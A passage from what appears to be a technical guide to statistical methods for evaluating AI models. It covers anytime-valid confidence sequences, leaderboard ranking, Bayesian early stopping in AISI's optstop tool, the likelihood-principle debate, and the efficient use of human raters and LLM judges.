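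The guarantee also fails if the gambler can predict the next result from something other than the hypothesis. Suppose the model always answers half the prompts safely and the other half unsafely, so its true rate is 50%, and the company collects five answers to each prompt. A gambler who bets against 50% can stake nothing on the first answer to each prompt and then stake 1 on each of the other four matching it. Each of those four bets multiplies his wealth by 1.5, so after two prompts he has 25.6 units and the company has dropped the true rate from its interval.

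The remedy is to treat all the answers to one prompt as a *block* and settle a single bet on their average. An agent's turns within one episode should also form a block, because a bad start tends to hurt the later turns. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Ziyao Wang, 2026), which tests whether vision models really read stock charts, provides an e-process for blocks so that evaluators who pay for each model call can stop between episodes.

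A confidence sequence also does not correct completion-order bias, so the company should settle the bets in the order it drew the tasks, not the order they finish.

### Using the results of earlier models

A company that tests a new model on an old benchmark usually has earlier models' results on the same questions. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, July 2026) uses such results to narrow a confidence sequence. A statistical model fitted to the old results predicts how likely the new model is to answer each question correctly, and updates its predictions after every answer.

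If the evaluator picks questions with equal probability, each answer gives a reading of the new model's accuracy:

reading = average prediction over all questions + (result − prediction for this question)

Suppose the average prediction is 80% and the prediction for the chosen question is 90%. A correct answer gives a reading of 90%, and a wrong one gives −10%. A single reading can fall outside the range from 0% to 100%, but the readings are right on average even if the predictions are bad, because the difference between score and prediction corrects any error in the average prediction. Good predictions reduce the spread between readings. If they matched the new model's true success rate on each question, differences in difficulty between questions would add no variance, leaving only the randomness of the model's answers. A gambler can bet on these readings as he would on scores.

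Hsu and Shekhar compare this with a second method, which they call *reverse information projection*. For each candidate accuracy, it finds the set of success rates that has that average and is hardest to tell apart from the predictions. It then multiplies the evidence by the probability of the observed result under the predictions, divided by its probability under that set. If the predictions are exactly right, no valid method gathers evidence faster on average. Errors in the predictions hurt this method more than they hurt betting, because they directly reduce the growth of evidence instead of only adding noise.

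The experiments also tested rules for choosing the most informative question at each step. They simulated five kinds of new model on 500 questions, with predictions based on real results from a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. No rule was best for every kind of model, and picking questions at random, combined with the betting method, was competitive for all five. A drawback of favoring informative questions is that the evaluator has to correct for unequal selection. The corrected readings for questions with a very small chance of selection can be so extreme that the gambler must keep his stakes low to avoid debt.

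The approach is promising but not ready to rely on. All the new models were simulated, with only 16 runs for each kind, and the intervals shrank more slowly when the new model differed from the earlier ones. All the methods compared use predictions, so the experiments don't show how much the old results help compared with a confidence sequence built without them. Hsu and Shekhar warn that their practical algorithm checks only a few hundred candidate values and isn't a valid confidence sequence in general.

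### Ranking many models

A leaderboard involves many comparisons, and people look at it while results are still arriving. With 395 models there are 77,815 pairs and 155,630 possible claims, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" count separately. The usual aim is to control the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of making even one false claim in the ranking.

The simplest protection is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% equally among the claims. With 155,630 claims, a gambler needs 20 × 155,630, or about 3.1 million units, before the evaluator may accept his claim. His wealth grows exponentially when the claim is true, so getting from 1 unit to 3.1 million takes only about five times as many items as getting from 1 to 20.

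Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to human votes in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In their method, SERPANT, people choose the better of two models' answers, and each pair of models has its own e-processes. SERPANT is meant to replace ranking methods that assume a fixed number of votes, whose guarantees fail when evaluators use the results so far to choose the next pair. It picks pairs as in a tournament, so that most votes go to the models that are hardest to separate, and it can identify the top few models without ranking the rest. Gu and colleagues expect early stopping to save substantial annotation costs.

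According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT uses the Bonferroni correction and then infers further comparisons, concluding that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. They point out that votes don't always follow this pattern. People may usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no ranking describes their preferences.

Khosravi and Huo's own method, from September 2026, ranks models that all answer the same items. It uses the fact that average scores always produce a consistent ranking. The method starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties (13 orderings for three models), and eliminates orderings as evidence against them builds up. For example, the ordering with B first, A second and C third is wrong if A is better than B, C is better than A, or C is better than B. If the gamblers who bet on these three claims have 90, 0 and 0 units, their average is 30, which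 is above the threshold of 20, so the evaluator eliminates the ordering. When every remaining ordering puts A above B, the evaluator can report that A is better.

Only one ordering is true, so the chance of ever dropping it is at most 5%. As long as the true ordering remains, every reported comparison is correct. The method averages the gamblers' wealth because an average of e-processes is also an e-process, however strongly the models' scores depend on one another. Multiplying the e-processes would generally require the scores to be independent, which they aren't when models answer the same items. There are 545,835 orderings for eight models, so for larger leaderboards Khosravi and Huo use either a faster rule that may miss some comparisons or an optimization program that gives the exact answer.

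The error rate was first checked in a simulation where six equally good models answered 2,000 items and an evaluator checked the results 200 times. Ordinary rank intervals, which already correct for the number of pairs, produced at least one false claim in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned check, the same intervals produced false claims in less than 4% of runs. The new method produced them in 1.6% of runs with all 200 checks.

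The savings come from stopping models at different times. To find the top three models, the evaluator can stop running each model as soon as it is settled whether that model is in the top three. The wealth in every comparison that involves the stopped model then stays at its current value, and the guarantee still holds. In a simulation with 20 models, this took 22% of a full evaluation, compared with 84% when every model kept running until all 20 were settled.

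Khosravi and Huo then replayed stored results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, with 50 random orders of the questions in each of six benchmarks. The table gives the cost of settling top-three membership as a share of running every model on every question:

| Benchmark | Questions | Cost | Models settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 6.2% | 100% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 15.2% | 100% |
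| GSM8K | 1,319 | 16.7% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 27.3% | 97.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 36.9% | 99.5% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 47.3% | 99.5% |

No run produced a false claim. The 6.2% for MMLU is the best of the six results, and it depends on which models are compared. Most of the 395 models were far from the top three and could be retired almost at once. Among only the 20 best models, the same question took 31% of a full MMLU evaluation, and on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande retirement saved almost nothing. The 395-model comparison still took more total work, equal to about 24 full evaluations of a single model (6.2% of 395), compared with about six for the 20 models (31% of 20).

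In the simulation with 20 models, Khosravi and Huo also tried a design with ten planned looks and Pocock's boundary. At about the same cost, it settled every model in 56% of runs, compared with 99% for their own method. The comparison slightly favors their method because only their method accounts for the benchmark's limited size. A finite population correction would have let the z-test do so too, although Khosravi and Huo say a z-test can't.

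A single planned look halfway through a benchmark, where the finite size matters less, is a fairer test. In that test, the new method established at least as many true differences among the 20 best models as the strongest ordinary method on five of the six benchmarks. After a quarter of the questions, the ordinary methods were up to eight percentage points ahead.

The evaluator has to fix the list of models before the run, because a model added later would create orderings that the 5% error budget doesn't cover. A leaderboard that accepts new models all year would need to reserve part of that budget for them.

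## Stopping when a Bayesian estimate is precise enough

Being free to stop at any moment means collecting more answers for the same precision. In the company's example, a betting interval needed about 3,600 answers to become as narrow as an ordinary interval at 1,000. Bayesian statistics seems to let a run stop at any moment without the extra answers, because a Bayesian interval depends on the data and not on the reason for stopping. AISI relies on this in optstop, a free add-on for Inspect that Pilditch presented in August 2026. Optstop recomputes the interval as results come in and ends the run once the interval is narrow enough.

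### From a prior to an interval

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown rate before any data are collected. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data at each possible rate. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the *posterior*. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

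Suppose the pharmacist marks 12 answers and finds 9 safe. If the true rate is θ, the likelihood of her sequence of marks is

θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

With a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the posterior has a mean of 71% and a 95% credible interval from 46% to 91%. Given the prior and the model, the true rate lies in that range with 95% probability. A 95% confidence interval doesn't support such a statement about a single result, because its 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true rate if the procedure were repeated many times.

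### Pooling information across items

A single rate isn't enough when prompts differ in difficulty. A *hierarchical model* gives each prompt its own rate and treats these rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the prompts together. Suppose the common distribution has a mean of 70% and counts for as much as ten attempts. The estimate for one prompt is then

(safe answers + 7) / (attempts + 10)

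A prompt with one safe answer out of one gets an estimated safe rate of 73%, ten out of ten gives 85%, and none out of ten gives 35%. Estimates for prompts with few attempts stay close to the common mean, while estimates for prompts with many attempts depend mostly on those prompts' own results. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

Partial pooling can remove the bias from stopping repeats early. The earlier rule stops after a safe first answer and otherwise makes a second attempt. When half the prompts get safe answers 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, the true mean is 50%, but averaging the prompts' own scores gave 54.5% and pooling all the attempts gave 39%. A Bayesian who knew about the two kinds of prompt would estimate a prompt's rate as 82% after a safe first answer, 50% after "unsafe, safe" and 11% after two unsafe answers. These estimates average exactly 50%, although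 the calculation ignores the stopping rule. The correction depends on how well the assumed distribution of rates matches the prompts, and with a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the average would be 48%.

### One update in optstop

optstop divides the evaluation into groups, usually one model on one task. For pass/fail scores it works with log-odds, a scale on which 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. The prior for the group's average log-odds is a normal distribution centred on 0, which puts about 95% of the probability between success rates of 5% and 95%. The spread between items has its own prior. After a set number of finished attempts, an update goes as follows:

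1. optstop counts the attempts and successes on each item.
2. A simulation draws thousands of combinations of group average, spread and item rates, in proportion to their posterior probability.
3. optstop averages the item rates within each draw, using only the items tried so far.
4. It finds the shortest range that contains 97% of these averages.
5. If the range is narrower than the group's threshold, for example 5 percentage points, optstop skips the group's remaining attempts.

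A second threshold ends the repeats of a single item, using a simpler calculation based only on that item's results. By Pilditch's formula, an item that has passed ten times out of ten has an interval about 25 points wide, and the width falls below 5 points only after nearly 60 passes in a row. If both thresholds are 5 points and each item has at most ten repeats, only the group rule can stop testing early.

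The fallback stops a group whose interval has almost stopped shrinking. optstop fits a straight line to the last 15 widths and by default requires a slope of less than 0.001 points per update. An interval that is 5 points wide after 2,000 attempts typically still narrows by about 0.0125 points with every ten more attempts, so the fallback would rarely apply in a run of that size. It would never have applied in Pilditch's main tests. When he made the slope limit 100 times looser, the fallback ended nine simulated runs with 75% to 81% of the attempts unused, regardless of the precision he had requested. He notes that the fallback's behaviour at the default setting remains untested. A separate safeguard requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

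Pilditch assumes that results within a group are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, and that items come in random order. A file that runs from easy to hard breaks these assumptions, and so does a provider who changes the model during the run. Splitting a mixed task into more uniform groups can help with the first problem. Inspect can shuffle the items but doesn't by default. Even a shuffled run can have completion-order bias, because optstop updates on finished attempts.

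### Results in nine settings

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with ten attempts per item. Eight settings had 200 items, and one had 198 because two failed to load. He ran all the attempts while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so the early-stopping score and the full-run score came from the same answers.

The pass/fail settings were GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems (about 5% correct), GPT-4o on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (about 50%) and GPT-4o on the knowledge test MMLU (about 83%). In the other six, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did writing tasks with a limit of 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens per answer, which produced low, middling and high scores. Three of these settings used whole marks from 0 to 10, and three used continuous scores. The last column gives the full score minus the stopped score, in percentage points, for the items that both include:

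| Scores | Performance | Attempts saved | Items tried | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Low | 84% | 200 | +0.6 |
| Pass/fail | Middle | 59% | 198 | −1.1 |
| Pass/fail | High | 77% | 200 | +0.5 |
| Whole marks | Low | 75% | 200 | 0.0 |
| Whole marks | Middle | 57% | 200 | +0.1 |
| Whole marks | High | 92% | 152 | −0.6 |
| Continuous | Low | 97% | 54 | +0.1 |
| Continuous | Middle | 93% | 142 | 0.0 |
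| Continuous | High | 95% | 100 | +0.3 |

Over all items, stopping changed the score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. Pilditch also pooled the differences on shared items across the nine settings and found an effect of +0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003.

The pooled figure is weak evidence about pass/fail scores because it gives the most weight to the most precise settings, and the three pass/fail settings together get only about a twentieth of the weight. The separate results for these three settings are less certain. On GPQA Diamond, the stopped score was 1.1 points too high, with a 94% interval from 0.7 points too low to 2.9 points too high.

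In four settings, the run stopped before trying every item. Inspect repeated no item until it had tried them all, and the interval covers only the mean of the items tried so far. When scores vary little between attempts, that interval can become narrow within the first pass. Some tasks may therefore get no attempt, even though, as AISI points out, every task stays eligible under optstop. The largest change, 0.022, occurred in the high continuous setting, where the run had tried only half the items. On those 100 items the change was 0.003, so nearly all of the 0.022 came from the untried items.

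When scores are whole marks, optstop tracks the most common mark instead of the average, so its interval doesn't apply to an average score. Pilditch replayed each setting in 15 random orders. In the whole-mark settings, the interval contained the full run's average in only 13 of 45 replays.

### Savings compared with what

Ten attempts on each of 200 items is generous. Without any stopping rule, planning one attempt per item would cut the number of attempts by 90%, and planning three would cut it by 70%. Zhou and colleagues recommended a pilot of two or three attempts per item, followed by new items. The pass/fail runs in Pilditch's tests stopped after an average of 1.6, 4.1 and 2.3 attempts per item, so much of the saving came from dropping repeats that a smaller plan would not have included.

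In another test, with 100 items and five attempts on each, optstop saved 59.5% of the attempts over three tasks. On the two pass/fail tasks it saved 52% and 46%. With the same design but a threshold of 20 points instead of 5, it saved 92%. AISI says that designs with fewer planned attempts may save less, but that cutting even a few attempts can be worthwhile when each one is long and expensive.

A fixed random sample of the right size can also be about as accurate as one stopped by optstop. Pilditch averaged the scores from fixed samples over 100 random item orders. At the sizes where optstop had stopped, these averages were within 1.7 points of the full pass/fail scores. Optstop's advantage, as with Arviv and colleagues' method, is that the evaluator doesn't need to know the right size beforehand.

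### Why Bayesians ignore the stopping rule

Suppose two pharmacists mark the same 12 answers and both find 9 safe. The first had planned to mark 12 answers. The second had planned to stop at the third unsafe answer, which was the twelfth. If the true safe rate were 50%, a result at least this good would occur 7.3% of the time under the first plan and 3.3% under the second, so only the second result is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The unbiased estimates of the safe rate also differ, at 75% and 82%. If both pharmacists start with the same prior, they get the same Bayesian posterior.

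Bayesians defend this with the *likelihood principle*, the subject of a book by Berger and Wolpert (1988), *The likelihood principle*. According to the principle, all the evidence that an experiment provides about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood function of the observed data. Allan Birnbaum derived it in 1962 from premises that many statisticians find easier to accept. Shaw (2022), in *Statistical Inference Lecture One*, states one version of them:

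- *Indifference*: two outcomes of one experiment are equal evidence if they are equally probable whatever the true rate is.
- *Conditionality*: if a random draw decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that took place matters.

The example of the two pharmacists shows how the proof works. The first design produces 9 safe and 3 unsafe answers with probability 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The second produces the same counts with probability 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³, because fewer orders are possible when the last answer must be unsafe. If a random draw picks the first design with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 4/5, each outcome has probability 44 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ in this larger experiment, so by indifference they are equal evidence. By conditionality the draw is irrelevant, so the two results are also equal evidence without it.

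The same reasoning covers any rule that uses only the data so far. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) shows that the likelihood is then the product of a factor that depends on the unknown quantity and a factor from the stopping rule that does not depend on it. The second factor cancels when the Bayesian rescales the posterior. For comparing two hypotheses, *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) gives the intuition that a stopping rule makes some results more likely, but by the same factor under both hypotheses.

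Even the Bayesian statistician L. J. Savage found this idea hard to accept at first. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes him on hearing it from George Barnard in 1952. He was shocked that a fellow statistician could propose something "so patently wrong", but he later found it hard to believe that anyone could resist it.

### The frequentist reply

A frequentist judges a method by its performance over repetitions, which depends on the stopping rule. The blog post *u phil blogging the likelihood principle new summary* (2012) describes an experimenter who tests whether a mean is zero and samples until the sample mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens after 169 observations. Under the likelihood principle, her result is the same evidence as an identical result from an experimenter who had planned 169 observations from the start.

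But she was certain to get such a result eventually, even if the true mean was zero. With a flat prior, which favours no value of the mean, her 95% credible interval is the same as the ordinary confidence interval, so the false-alarm rates that Armitage and colleagues calculated apply to both. If the true mean was zero and she looked up to ten times, stopping as soon as the interval excluded zero, she would wrongly exclude zero in 19% of runs. Frequentists conclude that she must report and account for the stopping rule. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* says that for a frequentist, leaving it out is "really no better than making up data".

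A Bayesian can answer that the flat prior is the problem. If a mean of exactly zero is a serious possibility, the prior should give it some weight. Suppose she gives equal prior probability to a mean of zero and to a mean drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the sample mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero after 169 observations, the posterior odds are nearly 2 to 1 in favour of zero, so she would not claim a difference.

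The dispute is therefore about what an interval is for. The stopping rule matters if the interval should contain the true value at a stated rate over many runs, whatever that value is, but not if it should express what one data set implies, given a prior. According to *The likelihood principle*, coverage and significance levels are unsuitable as measures of evidence. A frequentist who still wants to use them that way has to reject the likelihood principle, and therefore also indifference or conditionality.

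### What each side guarantees

A Bayesian analysis can guarantee that the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule and that posterior probabilities are right on average over the prior. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that illustrates the second guarantee. Rouder generated 40,000 data sets, half from a hypothesis with a mean of zero and half from one with means drawn from a prior. He stopped each run when the odds reached 10 to 1 in favor of either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among runs that ended at the same odds, the ratio of runs from one hypothesis to runs from the other was close to those odds.

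These guarantees have conditions:

- The prior must not depend on the data or the design. Some standard "objective" priors do depend on the design, and they would give the two pharmacists different posteriors. optstop's prior for single items depends on the data, and Pilditch acknowledges that the stopping-rule argument doesn't cover it. The prior for groups is fixed.
- The stopping rule may depend on the unknown rate only through the recorded data. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) explains that a rule with any other connection to it carries information of its own. A 48-hour limit is such a rule if failed attempts take longer and the analysis ignores their duration.
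- The prior and the model must be adequate. *Safe Testing* (2019) makes this point about purely Bayesian methods in general.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. De Heide and Grünwald argue that only someone whose prior closely matches their real beliefs can claim to handle early stopping fully. Most people choose priors for convenience, and the resulting probabilities can be wrong for particular true values even though they are right on average over the prior. In *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) consider this average guarantee a useful sanity check for exploratory work but too weak for decisions about health or money. Their results concern hypothesis tests, not interval estimates, but a credible interval also depends on its prior.

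A frequentist method guarantees its stated coverage whatever the true value is, as long as it accounts for repeated looks at the data and the sampling assumptions hold. Its intervals are wider than Bayesian intervals with a weak prior, which are about as wide as an ordinary interval for one planned analysis.

Both guarantees can apply to the same calculation. A *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Hendriksen and colleagues show that if a single fully specified hypothesis is true, the Bayes factor against it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks. The gambler in the previous section who set his stakes by a running estimate of the safe rate was computing a Bayes factor with a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. The betting interval keeps every rate whose Bayes factor has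 stayed below 20. This is a stricter requirement than containing 95% of the posterior.

The dispute often makes little practical difference when a rule stops the run based on the interval's width. The score affects the width only indirectly, because results near 0% or 100% vary less and so reach the threshold sooner. With one attempt per item and a true rate p, the bias in a long run of n items is roughly (2p − 1)/n. At a rate of 70%, narrowing a 97% interval to 5 points wide takes about 1,580 items, so the bias is about 0.03 points. Loose thresholds are riskier because they can stop a run before this approximation holds. With a threshold of 20 points, optstop ended one pass/fail test after only 24 attempts, which is too few.

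### Narrow intervals that miss

In Pilditch's own simulation, the 94% credible intervals contained the true success rate only about 80% of the time when that rate was between 10% and 90%. This is a larger problem than early stopping. He generated pass/fail results for 20, 50 or 100 items that differed moderately in difficulty, with ten attempts on each.

Pilditch attributes this gap to limited samples and to the models' indirect way of estimating the population mean. Early stopping can't have caused it, because every simulated run had a fixed size. The choice between two hierarchical models didn't cause it either, because he also tried the model that matched how he generated the data, and its coverage was 81%.

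The second explanation accounts for almost all of it. The interval is for the mean of the items tried, but the simulation checked it against the mean of the population the items came from. In this design, differences between items and randomness between repeats contribute equally to the variance of the score, and the interval reflects only the randomness between repeats. It therefore extends 1.88 standard errors either side of the estimate if the standard error is for the mean of the items tried, but only 1.33 if it is for the population mean, so it covers the population mean about 82% of the time. The same calculation predicts an average width of 7.1 points, and Pilditch reports 7.0.

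The random-order replays had seemed much more reassuring because they compared the stopped interval with the full run's score, a comparison that doesn't measure the uncertainty about other items. In the pass/fail and continuous settings, the interval contained that score in all 90 replays.

The GPQA Diamond run suggests how large that uncertainty can be. Half the answers were correct, so single results had a variance of 0.25. For the interval to be 5 points wide after 815 attempts, about 0.11 of this must have been variance between repeats of the same question, and the other 0.14 or so came from differences between questions. The formula for the population mean then gives a 97% interval of about 6 points on either side, compared with the 2.5 that optstop requires. Unlimited repeats of the 198 questions would hardly narrow it. Reaching 2.5 points on either side for the population would take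 about 1,900 questions with one attempt each, almost ten times as many as the benchmark has.

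## Spending limited rater time

In the medicine example, the model writes an answer in seconds, but the pharmacist needs two minutes to mark it. When human marks are scarce, a company that wants to stop early should first decide who will mark which answers, because a good plan can give the same precision with far fewer marks.

### More answers or more marks per answer

Suppose the company can pay for 600 marks. It could mark 600 answers once each or 200 answers three times each. The marks vary for several reasons. Some answers are safer than others (*item variance*), and some pharmacists are stricter than others (*rater variance*). The rest is *residual variance*, which includes disagreements about particular answers and a pharmacist's own inconsistency. If the pharmacists share the work equally, the variance of the average mark is

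item variance / answers + rater variance / pharmacists + residual variance / marks

Suppose 70% of all marks are "safe". A single mark then has a variance of 0.21, of which 0.12 might come from items, 0.01 from raters and 0.08 from the residual. A rater variance of 0.01 means that pharmacists' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 10 points. The table gives each part of the variance in squared percentage points:

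| Answers × marks on each | Pharmacists | Item part | Rater part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 × 1 | 6 | 2.0 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 4.5 points |
| 200 × 3 | 6 | 6.0 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 4.9 points |
| 600 × 1 | 30 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 points |
| 200 × 3 | 30 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 points |

Marking more answers once each is better with either number of pharmacists, because it reduces the item part and leaves the rest unchanged. But the number of pharmacists matters more. The ordinary formula for a proportion treats the 600 marks as independent and gives a standard error of 1.9 points, less than half the correct figure for six pharmacists.

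The rater part of the variance disappears if the company only wants to know what these six pharmacists would say. It also largely cancels in a comparison of two models if every pharmacist marks both models' answers. Marking each answer twice becomes worthwhile when new answers are expensive, as they can be with agents. With these variances, that happens once a new answer costs more than three marks do.

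Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated what happens when evaluators ignore differences between raters. They created two imitation models, one that rated content as people do and a worse one with 30% of its ratings scrambled, and looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to tell them apart. The ratings came from real datasets in which the same people rated many items. Some simulations kept each person's ratings together, while others drew the ratings for each item separately, as if raters had no habits.

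One dataset contained social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored raters' habits, 500 ratings were enough to separate the two models on accuracy. When it kept each batch's raters together, 2,500 were needed. The simulation tried only a few budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. For other measures of performance, the simulated increase was twofold to fivefold.

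Pandita and colleagues advise evaluators to consider collecting more ratings per item than the usual three to five. This seems to contradict the table above because several of their measures compare the whole spread of opinion on each item, which a single rating can't show. When they measured accuracy against the majority vote on the toxicity comments, one rating per comment worked best. In another of their datasets, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations, so the only way to add people was to add ratings per item. An evaluator who wants an average score should recruit more raters and spread them over more items. The evaluator must also record who gave each rating, because the rater part can't be estimated without it.

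### A judge for every answer and a person for some

Another language model can mark all 1,000 answers for very little money. Its marks are *surrogate scores*, cheap predictions of what the pharmacist would say. In *two-phase sampling*, the judge marks everything and the pharmacist marks a random part. Every human mark equals the judge's mark plus the difference between the two, so the same is true of the averages:

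estimate = average judge mark over all answers + average (human − judge) over the answers with both marks

The first term has no sampling error for the pool, because the judge has marked every answer. The second is an average over a random sample, so it is unbiased. Statisticians call the sum a *difference estimator*.

Suppose the judge calls 78% of the 1,000 answers safe. The pharmacist marks a random 200, with these results:

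| | Pharmacist: safe | Pharmacist: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: safe | 136 | 24 |
| Judge: unsafe | 4 | 36 |

The pharmacist marked 140 answers safe and the judge marked 160, so the average difference is −10 percentage points and the estimate is 78% − 10% = 68%. The pharmacist's marks alone would give 70%. The estimate is lower because the judge marked 80% of the sample safe but only 78% of the pool, which suggests that the sample was slightly too favorable.

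The differences have a variance of 0.13, compared with 0.21 for the pharmacist's marks. This lowers the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.3, with the finite population correction applied to both. To get the same precision without the judge, the pharmacist would need to mark about 290 answers.

A poor judge doesn't bias the estimate, because the second term corrects for the judge's average error. If a judge marks everything safe, its average is 100% and the average difference is −30 points, so the estimate is 70%, with the same standard error as the pharmacist's marks alone. A judge that flips a coin is worse because it adds noise to every difference, which raises the standard error to about 4.3 points.

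The company can limit the damage by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = average human mark + weight × (judge's average over the pool − judge's average over the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's marks. The best weight is the slope of a line fitted to human marks against judge marks. Here it is 0.75, which gives an estimate of 68.5% and a standard error of 2.2 points. The best weight for the coin-flipping judge would be close to 0. Fitting the weight to the same sample introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

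The calculation treats the human mark as the truth, so it doesn't correct for a pharmacist's bias. If one strict pharmacist marks all 200 answers, the estimate reflects that strictness. With six pharmacists and the rater variance assumed earlier, differences between raters alone contribute a standard error of about 4 points, which no judge can reduce.

### How many human marks to buy

Evaluators often compare an automated judge with people on a convenient set of items, find good agreement, and then rely on the judge alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) argues against this for medical and safety evaluations, where undetected errors matter. In the example, the judge and the pharmacist agree on 86% of the answers, yet the judge's own score is about 10 points too high. Agreement can also depend heavily on the question. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in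 which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Kim instead treats the judge as a supplement and works out how many human marks a study needs. Let n* be the number of human marks that would be enough without a judge, and N the number of items the judge marks. R² is the squared correlation between human marks and the predictions made from the judge's marks. Kim's variance formula, rearranged, gives the number of human marks as

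human marks = (1 − R²) / ( 1/n* − R²/N )

Suppose 200 human marks would be enough without a judge, and R² is 0.7. If the judge marks 2,000 items, people need to mark only 65. If it marks 400, they need to mark about 93. However many items the judge marks, people must still mark at least n* × (1 − R²), which here is 200 × 0.3 = 60.

A weak judge saves very little human marking. With n* = 100 and R² = 0.1, doubling the judge's items from 200 to 400 reduces the human marks needed from 95 to 92. With R² = 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25. In the medicine example, R² is about 0.43, so the pharmacist's 200 marks and the judge's 1,000 together estimate the population mean about as precisely as 300 human marks alone would.

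The formula needs a value of R² from a pilot study, and if that value is too high, the company will buy too few marks. If it plans on 0.7 and buys 65 marks, but the true value is 0.4, those marks are worth about 106 instead of the 200 it wanted. The estimate remains valid, but its interval is 37% wider than planned.

The judge may also be better on some topics than on others. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, with R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. It takes at least 94 human marks to match the precision of 200, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Marking the same share of both groups would take about 101, so adjusting the split saves only 7%. In Kim's other examples, the saving reaches 12.9% when the R² values are 0.8 and 0.1, and is about 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. A bad split can waste many more marks. Marking 150 items in the first group and 45 in the second,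 195 in total, gives the same precision as the 94.

### When to call the expensive rater

So far the judge's marks have been almost free. They may not be if the judge is itself a large model that reasons at length. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, a study from Google DeepMind and its partners, include both costs. In their design the judge marks every answer, and a lottery sends some of them to the expensive rater. If every answer has the same chance, the best chance is

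√( (judge's cost / expensive rater's cost) × judge's error / (variance of expensive marks − judge's error) )

The judge's error is its average squared difference from the expensive rater. For yes-or-no marks, this is the share of answers on which they disagree, which is 14% in the example. If a judge's mark costs 2% as much as a pharmacist's, the formula gives √(0.02 × 0.14 / 0.07) = 20%, so the pharmacist should mark one answer in five. The company then gets the same precision as with the pharmacist alone, for about 19% less money. If the judge disagreed with the pharmacist on more than 20.6% of the answers, it would not be worth using in this way, and the pharmacist should mark every answer.

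Angelopoulos and colleagues also vary the probability that the expensive rater marks an answer, raising it where the judge is more likely to be wrong. The best probability is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that answer, and when that error is high enough, the expensive rater always marks the answer.

The method was tested by estimating how often a Gemini model would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of comparisons between models. The Gemini model, which judged each pair ten times, served as the expensive rater in place of a person, and a much smaller model served as the cheap rater. Sampling with a varying chance reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the expensive rater alone. That is a modest target, which the expensive rater could reach with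 at most 100 marks.

Part of that success came from settings learned on other pairs of models, and the improvement was smaller when Angelopoulos and colleagues used the first 200 marks to learn the settings. Varying the chance also added little on two of the three main datasets, because the judge's stated uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly. They found the best fixed chance useful throughout, so it is the safer choice for a first evaluation.

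The calculation assumes the company can always produce more answers for the judge to mark. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave pools of limited size to future work. A company with only 1,000 answers should let the judge mark them all and use Kim's formula to see what each extra human mark is worth.

### Choosing the most useful answers

If the pharmacist is more likely to mark some answers than others, a plain average of the marks is biased. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 answers look harmless and 5% of them are unsafe, while the other 200 look worrying and 40% of them are unsafe. The true unsafe rate is 12%. If the pharmacist marks 100 answers from each group and finds 5 and 40 unsafe, the plain average is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%.

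*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by dividing each result by its chance of selection. Each selected harmless-looking answer counts as eight because it had a 1 in 8 chance, and each worrying one counts as two because it had a 1 in 2 chance. With 5 unsafe answers found in the first group and 40 in the second, the weighted total is 5 × 8 + 40 × 2 = 120 unsafe answers in 1,000, or 12%.

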